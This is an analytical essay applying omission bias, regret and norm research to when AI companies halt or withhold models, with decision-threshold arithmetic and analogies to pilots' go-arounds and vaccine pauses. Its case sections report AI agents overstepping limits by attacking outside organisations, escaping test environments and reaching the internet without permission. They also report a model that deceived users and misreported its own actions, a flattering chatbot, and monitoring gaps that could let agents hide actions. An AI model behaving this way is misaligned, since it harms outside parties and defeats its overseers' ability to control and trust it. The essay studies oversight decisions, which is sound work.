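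The goalkeepers are therefore good evidence that experienced professionals can regard acting as normal, though their example does little to show that this leads them to choose badly. The strategic defence would not help an AI company much, because most faults in a model do not change in response to the company's policy on pauses, although attackers who misuse the model might adapt to it.

### When carrying on looks like action

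Under the inaction effect, bad news makes people want to act. Halting a troubled system is an act, but carrying on can also look like one, so the effect doesn't guarantee that a company will halt. *Escalation of commitment* means putting more into a course of action that is going badly. Researchers usually explain it by people's reluctance to write off sunk costs, the money or effort already spent. Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, suggest that the wording of the choice also contributes.

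Their participants imagined being the vice-president of a technology company who had started a $10 million project to hide aircraft from radar. Half the budget was gone when a rival launched a better product. In one version, the project would close unless the vice-president authorised more money. In the other, it would continue unless she stopped it.

Participants were less willing to continue in the second version, where continuing required no act, which is the opposite of what omission bias predicts. In one experiment, 82 students in Hong Kong rated their willingness to continue from 0 to 100. The average was 57 when continuing required an act and 40 when stopping did. Three further experiments with American and Hong Kong participants found smaller gaps of about 8 to 11 points. The pooled effect was 0.37 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.21 to 0.53.

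Anticipated regret may not have caused this. In the last experiment, participants rated how much regret and joy they would feel if their decision turned out badly or well. The wording had no significant effect on the regret they expected, but it did affect the joy they expected if they continued and the project succeeded. That joy averaged 91 out of 100 when continuing was presented as the act and 80 when it was not. The thought of rescuing the project through their own efforts may have attracted them.

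Feldman and Wong also tried a version that labelled neither option as the act. Of 101 participants, 93 per cent thought that stopping the project required an act, but they split almost evenly on whether continuing did. An AI company's managers may be just as unsure about keeping a model in service. If so, asking them to "approve the recovery plan" could make continuing feel like decisive action.

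This complicates the idea of requiring a signature to keep a system running. The rule is meant to make continuing an action, so that people's reluctance to act favors stopping. But after bad news, a manager who wants to do something could satisfy that wish by signing, which would leave the faulty system on. Feldman and Wong used only one scenario and warn against drawing strong conclusions until others test more, so this risk is a reason to try out such a rule but not yet to reject it.

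### After a missed chance

A company may also have missed an earlier, better opportunity to halt. *Inaction inertia* is the tendency to pass up an opportunity after missing a more attractive one, even if the later one is still worth taking. Someone who misses a large discount on a television may refuse a smaller discount the next day, even though she wants the television. Psychologists have suggested that the smaller discount seems less valuable compared with the larger one, and that refusing it helps her avoid regret over missing the first.

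In *Inaction Inertia Effect*, Borborema, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) repeated the original 1995 experiment with 436 Brazilians and added a story about a streaming service. Everyone rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to accept the same final offer. Some had first missed a much better offer, some had missed a slightly better one, and the rest had received no earlier offer. The table gives the average ratings.

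| Offer | Missed a much better one | Missed a slightly better one | No earlier offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel stay | 5.6 | 7.2 | 5.9 |
| Car | 2.1 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Frequent-flyer programme | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.9 |
| Fitness centre | 3.3 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| Streaming service | 5.1 | 5.9 | 6.3 |

In every story except the one about frequent flyers, people were less likely to accept the offer after missing a much better one than after missing a slightly better one. Borborema and colleagues treat this as support for the effect. In the four original stories, 6 of their 12 comparisons matched the 1995 results. Their findings were closer to those of another replication from 2021.

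But only a comparison of the first column with the last shows whether a missed chance makes people less willing to act than they would otherwise have been. Willingness clearly drops only for the car and the streaming service. For the fitness centre, people who had missed a much better offer were more willing to accept than people who had missed nothing. Inaction inertia probably exists, but it seems to depend heavily on what is on offer.

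### Regret soon afterwards and years later

In 1994, Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec reported that people regret acts more in the short term and omissions more in the long term. A mistaken act has a definite result, which a person can start to repair or explain, whereas someone who never went to university can go on imagining how well it might have turned out.

Yeung's 2021 thesis, *Revisiting the temporal pattern of regret in action and inaction*, repeated four of the original five studies with 988 American online workers. Three showed the pattern again, but more weakly. The thesis measures each effect with *V*, a statistic that ranges from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. In two of the studies, the short-term effect fell from 0.53 to 0.23 and 0.24, and the long-term effects fell from 0.28 to 0.15 and from 0.24 to 0.10. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *The temporal pattern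 to the experience of regret*, lists the 2022 journal version as mixed.

The fourth study, about people's own regrets, failed to replicate. According to the online magazine Silicon Canals, 84 per cent of the 32 adults in the original study had named an omission as their greater lifetime regret. The effect size (*V*) fell from 0.56 in the original to 0.04 in the replication. Yeung suggests that "action" may have meant doing something in this study and changing something in the others.

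Richardson and Gilovich (2023) studied real regrets in *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*. Silicon Canals describes the data as 2,600 responses from visitors to a Chicago museum. Among visitors asked about the past few days, 58 per cent named an act as their biggest regret, compared with 51 per cent of those asked about their whole lives. Regret seems to shift towards omissions over time, but perhaps only until the two are equally common.

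Regrets about acting and not acting may also feel different. *Varieties of regret* (Gilovich, Medvec and Kahneman, 1998) found that regrets about acts mainly bring "hot" emotions such as anger. Kahneman had argued that long-term regrets about omissions are mostly wistful and not very painful. If he was right, an executive who imagines the days after a needless pause will expect sharper regret than one who imagines looking back in 20 years on a pause she never ordered.

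However, the comparison with lifetime regrets is loose, because a career that someone never tried has no date on which it went wrong. If a model injures people after the executive ignores a warning, the injury has a date, and the executive could regret the omission immediately and intensely, as the students expected the coach to do when he kept a losing team.

### Predictions for AI companies

None of these experiments involved AI developers. The following predictions are inferences from studies of students, online volunteers and imaginary investors. A company's revenue or legal duties could easily outweigh the effects found in those studies.

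The research on norms suggests that a company that routinely releases its models will withhold them too rarely. Omission bias alone implies the opposite, and in the running example it led an executive with an action weight of 2 to withhold a model whenever the probability of a fault was above 2 per cent. If her company has released every earlier model, has promised customers a date, and competes with rivals who do the same, all three of Feldman's kinds of normality favour releasing. She may then double the 4 units lost by withholding instead of the loss from a fault, which raises her threshold to 8 per cent. At a probability of 5 per cent, she would then release a model that omission bias alone would have led her to withhold.

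If the norm matters more, a company that has withheld one model should find it easier to withhold another at the same estimated risk. It should also be more reluctant to withhold a model after announcing a release date than before. Neither test is perfect, since missing an announced date has real consequences, but if a company behaved the same way in all of these cases, that would be evidence against the prediction.

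The football experiments suggest that companies will be slow to halt their systems before a visible incident and quick to halt them after one. A system that has run for a year without trouble resembles a winning team, so changing anything feels abnormal. An executive with an action weight of 2 waits to halt it until the probability of a fault exceeds 8 per cent. Once the system has publicly harmed someone, continuing feels abnormal, and she may instead double the 100 units of harm from continuing, which would lower her threshold to 2 per cent. She would then wrongly let the system run at a 5 per cent probability of a fault before the incident, and wrongly halt it at 3 per cent afterwards.

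An unbiased company would also halt more readily after most incidents, because an incident is evidence of a fault. A fair test would compare the company's responses to two warnings that imply the same probability and the same harm, such as a flaw that testers find privately and an equally serious one that a newspaper reports. The prediction fails if the company responds to both the same way. The newspaper report might also prompt some action other than a halt. Bar-Eli and colleagues conjecture that central banks in a weak economy feel pressure to "do something" so that they can at least claim to have tried. An AI company under that pressure might announce a new filter and leave the model running.

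Inaction inertia suggests that missing an early chance to halt a system will make a later halt less likely. Suppose a rollback on the first day would have prevented all 100 units of harm, but by the third week it can prevent only 50. The neutral threshold is now 8 per cent, so if the probability of harm is 20 per cent, the company should still halt, because it would lose 4 units to save an expected 10. An executive who remembers the first day may focus only on how much less the rollback would achieve now, and ordering it would draw attention to her delay. A manager who took over in the third week should find the same decision easier.

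This last prediction is the least certain, given how unevenly the effect appeared in Brazil. A company could also reasonably become less willing to halt over time, because three weeks without harm make it less likely that the fault is real. If the system does visible harm in the third week, the inaction effect should make the executive more willing to halt, while inaction inertia should make her less willing. No experiment described here shows which effect would be stronger.

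## Whether AI companies halt too late: the argument and the record

If managers resemble the people in these experiments, they will be slow to halt a system that has run without trouble and quick to halt one that has just hurt somebody. OpenAI and Anthropic made enough such decisions between April 2025 and November 2026 for a first test of this prediction. One could argue that omission bias makes these companies too slow to halt their systems.

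1. Halting a running AI system is an act, and letting it run is an omission.
2. The people who decide give harm from acts more weight than equal harm from omissions.
3. AI companies have halted their systems later than they would have if they had weighed all harms equally.
4. Lost revenue, competition and honest uncertainty do not explain the delay.
5. So omission bias is probably part of the reason why AI companies halt too late.

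The argument works only if all four premises are true. If companies have not halted late, there is no delay to explain, and if revenue or uncertainty accounts for the delay, omission bias is not needed to explain it. A version about anticipated regret would replace only the second premise with the claim that managers expect to regret a needless halt more than an equally harmful failure to halt.

### Three halts at OpenAI

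The first warning about the flattering GPT-4o update came before its release, when some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, although they did not identify flattery as the problem. The update had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI considered holding it back because of the testers' impressions alone, but decided against this and began the release on Thursday 24 April 2025.

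By Sunday, staff could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they removed much of the harm by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's message. The rollback began on Monday 28 April. OpenAI said it rolled the model back because of the flattery and its possible effects on users' mental health, and described the release as "the wrong call".

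In the second case, OpenAI discovered on 20 July 2026 that its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, were attacking Hugging Face, and it moved to shut them down, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. In late July it also began the two-week pause in training.

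When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, it said it had needed time to bring its monitoring, alignment and security up to standard. It said this had become urgent because of the attack and early evidence that its Astra model might be critically good at hacking. Yet the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

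OpenAI's agents had already escaped from their test environments at least three times in three weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an agent had also got around restrictions on an Australian government website for health statistics in June, and that OpenAI did not notify the authorities until September. It is unclear when OpenAI's managers learned of each incident.

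OpenAI's third halt followed an incident on 20 September 2026, when a research model on an information-search task sent queries to a public chatbot although it was not supposed to have internet access. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should then have stopped the run, but it failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

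OpenAI then stopped training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It said that the incident had exposed a gap in its network controls, and that work would resume once it had confirmed the repair and carried out its own attacks on the system to look for other weaknesses. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI abandoned the training run that had caused the incident and planned to train that model again from the start.

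### Two models held back

On 28 September, during that pause, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). According to Kobie's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (2026), internal tests had found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell people what it had or had not done.

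Users lost a better product, at least for a time. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, reported from a Wall Street Journal article that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by 18 November, so users waited between two and a half and seven weeks for an improved model, depending on the October date that OpenAI had in mind.

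OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told journalists that a model has to stay within the scope of its task without becoming lazy when the work gets difficult. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers of GPT-6.2 complained that the model got stuck in unproductive loops and ended some tasks too soon. The early endings could result from the extra caution, though OpenAI thought that some testers had missed its last-minute improvements.

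Anthropic's case is different because no particular warning preceded its delay. On 30 November 2026, the company said it had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and longer if safety had not improved enough by then. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The company planned to use the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it.

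The table sets out how long each company took and what was at stake on each side.

| Decision | Time from warning to decision | Harm from going ahead | Harm from holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o rollback, April 2025 | At least four days from the testers' doubts, one day after the fault was clear | Flattery, encouragement of anger and rash decisions | Loss of improvements to memory and freshness of data |
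| First training pause, July 2026 | About a week or two after OpenAI discovered the attack | More attacks on outside organisations | Two weeks of training, later delays to research |
| Second training pause, September 2026 | Over two and a half hours to stop the run | More unauthorised use of the internet | Eleven days without training or testing the best models |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld, September 2026 | Not public | Deception, actions that users had not asked for | Up to seven weeks without a better model |
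| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November 2026 | No specific warning | A less secure and perhaps less aligned model | At least six weeks of a narrow lead |

### Where halting was the act

The rollback of GPT-4o fits the argument best, because the model would have stayed in use unless staff replaced it. The training pauses fit too, since a training run continues until it finishes or somebody stops it.

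But in the other two cases, the company held back by not acting. Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra and starting the pretraining run would both have been acts, so omission bias would have favoured the choices OpenAI and Anthropic made. However cautious those choices look, they can't show that the companies are free of the bias.

The argument explains the release of the GPT-4o update less well. Before 24 April, withholding the update was the omission, and the testers had given OpenAI a reason to withhold it. A company reluctant to cause harm by acting would be expected to wait. The research on norms explains the decision better, because OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year and releasing another was the normal thing to do.

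In September 2026, OpenAI had an automatic shutdown meant to make halting the default. If it had worked, the run would have stopped without any action from the person who acknowledged the alert. It failed, so the run continued when that person did nothing. They may have wrongly assumed that the run had already stopped, or they may have known it was still going and hesitated to end it. Only hesitation would be a sign of omission bias.

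Once a company has paused, resuming is the action and staying paused is the omission, so omission bias should make the pause too long. OpenAI shows little sign of this. It ended its first training pause after two weeks, though some work stayed on hold. A model got around its improved safeguards 33 days after OpenAI announced them, which Kahn takes to mean that the improvements were insufficient. With hindsight, OpenAI seems to have resumed some work too early, which is easier to explain by what it stood to lose by waiting than by a reluctance to act.

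### What is known about the decision-makers

No published study appears to have measured omission bias or anticipated regret in people who decide whether to halt AI systems. The evidence that people overweigh harm from acts comes from other groups, such as the parents who refused vaccines and the participants who judged drugs already on the market more leniently. The closest match in occupation is in Feldman and Wong's study, where participants played the vice-president of a technology company. They were less willing to continue when continuing required no act, but the argument that AI companies halt too late depends on their being more willing.

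The companies' own explanations are of little help. OpenAI wrote about test results, user feedback and security standards, but never mentioned a fear of being the person who stopped a popular product. This is unsurprising, because people are often unaware of such motives, and a company's lawyers would not want to publish them.

The order of events fits the prediction that companies act slowly before a visible incident and quickly after one. OpenAI overrode its testers' doubts about GPT-4o but acted within a day once the model's flattery was obvious. It first paused training for safety reasons only after its agents had attacked another company, and it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra eight days after another escape. However, an unbiased company would also halt more readily after an incident. Comparing a company's responses to two equally serious warnings, one private and one public, could show whether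 it was biased, but these cases include no such pair.

Anthropic's pretraining delay fits the prediction less well, because the company said no incident had prompted it. But Anthropic's models had broken into real systems in July, and the industry had discussed such incidents all autumn. By November, Anthropic's managers may no longer have thought it normal to carry on.

### Whether the halts were late

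Some people close to the AI companies thought they halted too late. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. After the first two pauses, a commentator called Roon, whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed them but wrote, "Next time let's do it proactively", according to Nolan. These people know the business well, but by then they also knew how the summer had turned out, and knowing the outcome makes an earlier choice look worse than it did at the time.

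To show that a halt was late, a critic has to show both that the probability of a fault had passed the neutral threshold and that waiting was a mistake. In the running example, the first condition is enough, because the company faces only one decision and halting has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is above 4 per cent. A real company can often wait a day and look again, so waiting may be reasonable even above the threshold.

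Suppose that the 100 units of harm build up evenly over ten days, and that one day of watching would show for certain whether there is a fault. Halting now loses 4 units. Waiting loses nothing if the system is sound. If it is faulty, the company loses 10 units to the first day's harm and 4 more by halting on the second, or 14 in all. Halting immediately is therefore cheaper only when

14*p* > 4, or *p* > 29 per cent.

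If all the harm would happen on the first day, waiting risks the full 100 units, and the threshold is again 4 per cent. An unbiased company should sometimes wait at a probability of 20 per cent and sometimes halt at 5 per cent, depending on how fast the harm arrives and how much the company expects to learn.

The harm from a flattering chatbot builds up over many conversations, and users' reactions quickly reveal the fault. OpenAI's decision to watch GPT-4o over a weekend was therefore defensible, even if a few users were seriously harmed in that time. The release is harder to defend, because another week of testing would have had few downsides and OpenAI had no pre-launch test designed to detect flattery.

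An agent that has gone beyond its limits can do most of its damage within a few hours, so a delay of hours matters more in such a case than a delay of days did with GPT-4o. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule for top-priority alerts applied on 20 September, its staff missed the deadline by about two hours. This case is the clearest late halt of the five, although the known harm was a series of questions to a chatbot.

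Whether the first training pause came too late depends on when you start counting. If you count from 20 July, OpenAI stopped some work immediately and paused its training within a couple of weeks. If you count from the incident in June, the company was more than a month late. But managers cannot respond to a warning that has not reached them, and until the summer OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. A company may be to blame for not looking, but that is a different failure from seeing a 6 per cent risk and continuing anyway.

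### Revenue, rivalry and uncertainty

Companies have an obvious financial reason to continue. OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to go public when they paused training in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) asked whether financial ambitions would override the laboratories' concern for safety, and noted that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to talk less about AI's dangers.

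Investors do not always punish caution, though. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent to $106.45 on the day it announced its pretraining delay. Nobody can say how much the delay contributed to the rise, since the company had been listed for only 11 days and Amodei had published a long essay on regulation at the same time. But the rise gives little support to an executive's fear that a delay would sink the share price.

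A company can even benefit from being seen to halt. Nolan described OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look more attentive to safety while trying not to fall behind. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. If the first reader is right, Anthropic gave up little by pausing, and the pause is weak evidence that it will give up anything for safety.

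Rivalry probably matters more than a single day's share price. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead their Chinese rivals by more than a year. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. Companies would lose less if they agreed to slow down together, but TechSpot reports that Sam Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow development helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit.

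Rivalry can also give a company an unselfish reason to continue. In the same discussion of Anthropic's delay, RogerDearnaley imagined that development had about an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic moved quickly, but only 60 per cent if a rival did. On those figures, stopping alone and letting the rival lead would double the chance of a bad outcome, from 20 to 40 per cent. He offered the numbers as an illustration, and every company has a motive to believe that its rivals are more careless than it is. Still, someone who sincerely believed such figures would be slow to halt even without omission bias.

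The third rival explanation is uncertainty, and the release of GPT-4o shows how it can produce the wrong decision on its own. Suppose that the testers' doubts had put the probability of a harmful fault at 10 per cent, and that a sound model would please users in a trial 80 per cent of the time. If OpenAI thought that a faulty model would please them only 20 per cent of the time, then a successful trial should have reassured it:

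(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 2.7 per cent.

That is below the neutral threshold of 4 per cent, which seems to favour releasing the model. But people tend to like flattery, and if a flattering model pleases users 90 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives 11 per cent. That is slightly more than before the trial, and in that case OpenAI should have held the update back. These figures are invented, but OpenAI acknowledged that its trials lacked the signals needed to reveal the problem. It could have weighed every harm correctly and still released the model because it misunderstood what the trial had measured.

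Much of OpenAI's delay in 2026 also came from uncertainty about what its own agents had done. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and it found many of these incidents in a review that began only after the attack on Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, discovered weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had since fixed everything that affected its safeguards in use, but they had not checked the fixes.

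None of the three explanations fits the two-and-a-half-hour delay in September very well. An employee who has just acknowledged an alert is unlikely to be thinking about the share price or China, and the alert was correct. A broken shutdown mechanism and confusion about who should act would be enough to explain the delay, but hesitation may also have contributed. This delay is the only part of these cases where omission bias could have played a role, and that role would have been small.

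### Halts by governments and customers

If omission bias were the main obstacle to halting AI systems, it should slow down anyone who has to give the order, but the US government did not seem slow. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Officials had to act to bring about the withdrawal, and they did so on evidence that Anthropic considered thin.

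Unlike Anthropic, the officials' department lost no revenue and no ground to a competitor. This supports the view that incentives matter more than a general dislike of acting. But officials may also see intervening as their job, much as goalkeepers see diving as theirs. Outsiders also cannot judge how good the government's evidence was. Access returned within three weeks, which is consistent with either a false alarm or a problem that Anthropic had fixed.

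Companies also reverse small decisions readily. In April 2026, Anthropic published a post about three product changes that it had reverted. Undoing a recent change gives users back something they had before, so hardly anyone loses by it, and few people would blame the manager responsible. These reversals suggest that the company is not averse to reversing itself in general, but they are weak evidence of whether it would withdraw a whole model, where the loss is far larger and the blame easier to assign.

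Rollbacks seem to be common among businesses that use AI agents. In a survey by the communications company Sinch, 74 per cent of large firms had rolled back an AI agent. The figure needs caution because Sinch sells its own products to such firms. Even if it is accurate, it does not show that the firms acted promptly, because a firm that ignored complaints for six months counts the same as one that acted within an hour. It does suggest that rollbacks are becoming normal, and norm theory predicts that a manager will regret a needless rollback less when her peers have ordered them too.

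### Why public cases cannot settle the question

Outsiders usually learn little about a halt except its date. They do not know how likely the managers thought a fault was, how much harm they thought it would do or what they expected the halt to cost. In the running example, a company with an action weight of 2 would not pause until the true probability of a fault reached 8 per cent. The same would be true of a company that bore only half of the harm, expected a pause to prevent only half of it, or underestimated the probability by half. All four companies would pause on the same day, so the date would not show why they had waited. More cases of the same kind would not help, because whatever makes a halt an act for a manager usually also makes it expensive for her company. A product with millions of users, for example, is hard to switch off for both reasons.

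Comparing decisions to withhold a model with decisions to withdraw one might help reveal omission bias, which favours withholding and opposes withdrawing. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and left the earlier GPT-6 Astra in service, which appears to fit this pattern. But a company without this bias could have made the same decisions, because GPT-6.1 was more deceptive and withdrawing GPT-6 would have taken away a tool that people were already using.

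Rules further complicate the comparison, because when managers follow a policy written years before, the date of a halt is better evidence about the policy than about how they feel about acting. OpenAI, for example, slowed its development of Astra in August 2026 because its safety framework required it to, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

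The public record also leaves out most decisions to continue. If managers discuss a warning but keep the system running, and nothing happens, they have no reason to announce the discussion. Outsiders hear about it only if the system goes on to cause harm. OpenAI disclosed its testers' doubts about an update to GPT-4o when it explained the update's failure. It has not said how many of the five earlier updates went ahead over similar doubts and turned out well.

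Even a careful company looks reckless when the public hears only about the warnings that proved real. A company that receives 100 warnings, each with a 3 per cent chance of being real, should continue every time, because 3 per cent is below the neutral threshold. On average three of the warnings will be real, and the public will hear of three occasions on which the company was warned, carried on and hurt people. A company with an action weight of 2 that receives 50 warnings, each with a 6 per cent chance of being real, will also continue every time, wrongly, because 6 per cent is above the neutral threshold. It too will have three public failures on average. Nobody could tell the two companies apart without knowing about the warnings that came to nothing.

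Some halts are also hard to see from outside the company. In August 2026, Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, Axios reported. Two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused some of its training for several weeks. Without that disclosure, its record would have looked like that of a company that saw no need to stop.

Outside evaluators could fill part of this gap. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have employee-like access. If they recorded each warning when it arrived, along with the managers' estimate of the risk and their reason for continuing or halting, researchers could count the halts that managers considered and rejected. Until researchers have that count, the cases of 2025 and 2026 fit a company with a modest omission bias about as well as they fit one that has no such bias but worries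 about its rivals and monitors its models too little.

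## Setting shutdown thresholds and responding to incidents

A company can guard against omission bias without knowing whether the bias has delayed its past halts. It can decide in advance how likely a fault must be before it stops a system, and it can organise its response so that stopping doesn't depend on one reluctant person. The neutral threshold of 4 per cent is only a starting point, because it applies to a single decision, while a team handling an incident can decide again every morning.

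### The threshold for one more day

When the running example is spread over ten days, the system does 10 units of harm a day if the fault is real, and a pause loses 0.4 units a day whether there is a fault or not. Pausing for today has the lower expected loss when 10*p* is greater than 0.4, so the threshold is still 4 per cent.

Restarting usually has a cost of its own, however. Engineers have to bring the service back and check it, and customers have to repeat interrupted work. Suppose this costs 1 unit, however long the pause was. A pause of *n* days then loses 0.4*n* + 1 units and prevents 10*n* × *p*, so it is worthwhile when

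*p* > (0.4*n* + 1)/10*n*, which is 4 per cent plus 10 per cent divided by *n*.

| Length of pause | Neutral threshold | Threshold with an action weight of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 14% | 28% |
| 2 days | 9% | 18% |
| 5 days | 6% | 12% |
| 10 days | 5% | 10% |

On these figures, a manager who refuses a one-day pause at a probability of 10 per cent is not showing omission bias. She should, however, accept a ten-day pause at the same probability, because it would prevent ten times as much harm and still require only one restart.

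This suggests a way to tell whether a high threshold comes from a restart cost, which is a good reason, or from an action weight. A restart cost raises the threshold less as the pause gets longer, while an action weight of 2 doubles it at every length. The test isn't perfect, because a manager who hates giving the order, however long the pause, will behave as if restarting cost more than it does. But a company can measure the true restart cost in a drill and see how much reluctance remains after accounting for it.

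Restart costs can also make an unbiased company slow to resume. Once the system is off, the company will have to restart it eventually, so it loses only 0.4 units by keeping the system off another day. It may rightly set a threshold of 14 per cent for beginning a one-day pause and only 4 per cent for extending it.

### What the company learns while the system is off

The calculation so far assumes that nobody learns anything during the pause. Suppose instead that one day with the system off lets engineers establish for certain whether there is a fault. If there is none, they restart the next morning. If there is one, they keep the system off for the other nine days, which loses another 3.6 units. Pausing now loses 1.4 + 3.6*p*, and carrying on for ten days loses 100*p*, so pausing is cheaper when

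96.4*p* > 1.4, or *p* > 1.5 per cent.

The prospect of an answer has cut the threshold for a one-day pause from 14 per cent to 1.5.

Information gained during a pause counts in its favour only if the company could not have learned it with the system running. If the engineers can read the same logs either way, they could leave the system on for a day and halt it only if they find a fault. If the fault is real, which has probability *p*, this loses 10 units for the first day's harm, 3.6 for nine days off and 1 for the restart, giving an expected loss of 14.6*p*. The threshold for pausing at once is then about 13 per cent. An incident team should therefore ask whether stopping would make the investigation quicker or more reliable. It probably would if the model could tamper with its own logs, but it might not if the fault shows up only in conversations with real users.

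Irreversible harm calls for a lower threshold than repairable harm of the same size. If refunds and corrections could repair 8 of the 10 units of harm done each day, a day's pause would prevent only 2 units of lasting harm, and the threshold would be 20 per cent even with no restart cost. If the harm is the theft of customers' medical records, the company can repair none of it and the threshold stays at 4 per cent. Waiting also becomes less attractive, because the company can restart a paused system but cannot reverse a theft it discovers later. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open its *option value*. But pausing can also do permanent damage, for instance to a customer whose business depends on the service, and the company has to include that in the cost of pausing.

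### Pilots who land and regulators who stop

Airline pilots and drug regulators have faced similar choices for decades, and they seem to lean in opposite directions.

An approach to a runway is *unstable* if, for example, the aircraft is too fast or off its path below a set height. Airline policies then usually require a *go-around*, in which the crew climbs away and tries again. Blajev and Curtis (2017) report in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* that 3.5 to 4 per cent of approaches are unstable, and that crews abandon only about 3 per cent of those. They estimate that going around could prevent roughly half of all accidents.

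Not all of the other 97 per cent are mistakes. Crews reported that one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. Blajev and Curtis also accept that existing guidance may require go-arounds when the risk of landing is very low.

Their survey of 2,340 pilots also offers evidence about regret. Some of the pilots had recently both gone around and landed from an unstable approach, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to recall one of those decisions. When asked whether they should have decided differently, those who recalled landing averaged 4.2 on a six-point scale, and those who recalled going around averaged 1.4. Most of the landings had been normal, so the pilots were not reacting to a crash. If continuing to land counts as not acting, this is an inaction effect among experienced professionals. Blajev and Curtis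 doubt that pilots foresee this regret when they decide, and if they don't, it cannot help them choose.

Fear of the employer explains little of why pilots land from unstable approaches. Of the pilots who recalled landing from one, 45 per cent said their company reprimanded crews for doing so, and 4 per cent said it reprimanded crews for going around. But the pilots who landed had perceived much less danger at the time than those who went around. Some of them may have judged the danger correctly, since the go-arounds more often involved wind shear or a contaminated runway.

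On 13 April 2021, the US agencies responsible for vaccines recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine while they reviewed six cases of a rare and severe blood clot among recipients (CDC and FDA, 2021). Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses, so this was less than one case per million doses. The agencies lifted the pause ten days later.

Denmark suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine on 11 March, and Germany, France, Italy and Spain followed within days. The European Medicines Agency reviewed 25 cases of rare clotting disorders among about 20 million vaccinated people and concluded on 18 March that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks.

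An unbiased regulator might have ordered the American pause. Two other vaccines were available, so patients lost little, and the pause helped spread information. The Hospitalist reported that the agencies wanted to alert the public and give clinicians time to learn about the condition, which mattered because heparin, a common treatment for clots, could make these clots worse. The European suspensions are harder to defend because other vaccines were scarcer there.

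The simplest version of omission bias, a preference for not acting, doesn't explain why pilots carry on and regulators stop. Stopping is the act in both cases, so this version predicts that both will carry on. A version based on aversion to causing harm directly fits the regulators better. If a vaccine causes a clot, the health service gave the injection, while an unvaccinated person dies of a virus, so someone with this aversion would suspend the vaccine. But this version makes no clear prediction about a pilot, who is flying the aircraft whether it crashes on landing or during a go-around. If we chose a version for each case after seeing the result, we could explain any result.

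Norm theory fits both cases without such adjustments. Nearly all of a pilot's colleagues carry on, and it nearly always ends well. The regulators had just received reports of harm, and they regard responding to such reports as their job.

The contrast may also be weaker than it looks. The 3 per cent figure covers every unstable approach, while the vaccine cases are famous because regulators suspended use. Regulators also receive many safety reports that don't lead to a suspension, and a fair comparison would include them. Not all pilots are reluctant, either, since a couple of airlines reported that their crews followed the go-around policy nearly every time.

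### Triggers written before launch

Before launching a system, a company can list the events that will trigger a pause, such as a certain number of complaints in an hour. Whoever orders the halt is then following a rule, which makes halting the normal response and gives that person a defense if colleagues blame them. Agreed rules also have a practical benefit, according to Google's *Incident Response*, because a team that already knows how it will communicate and coordinate can concentrate on the incident itself.

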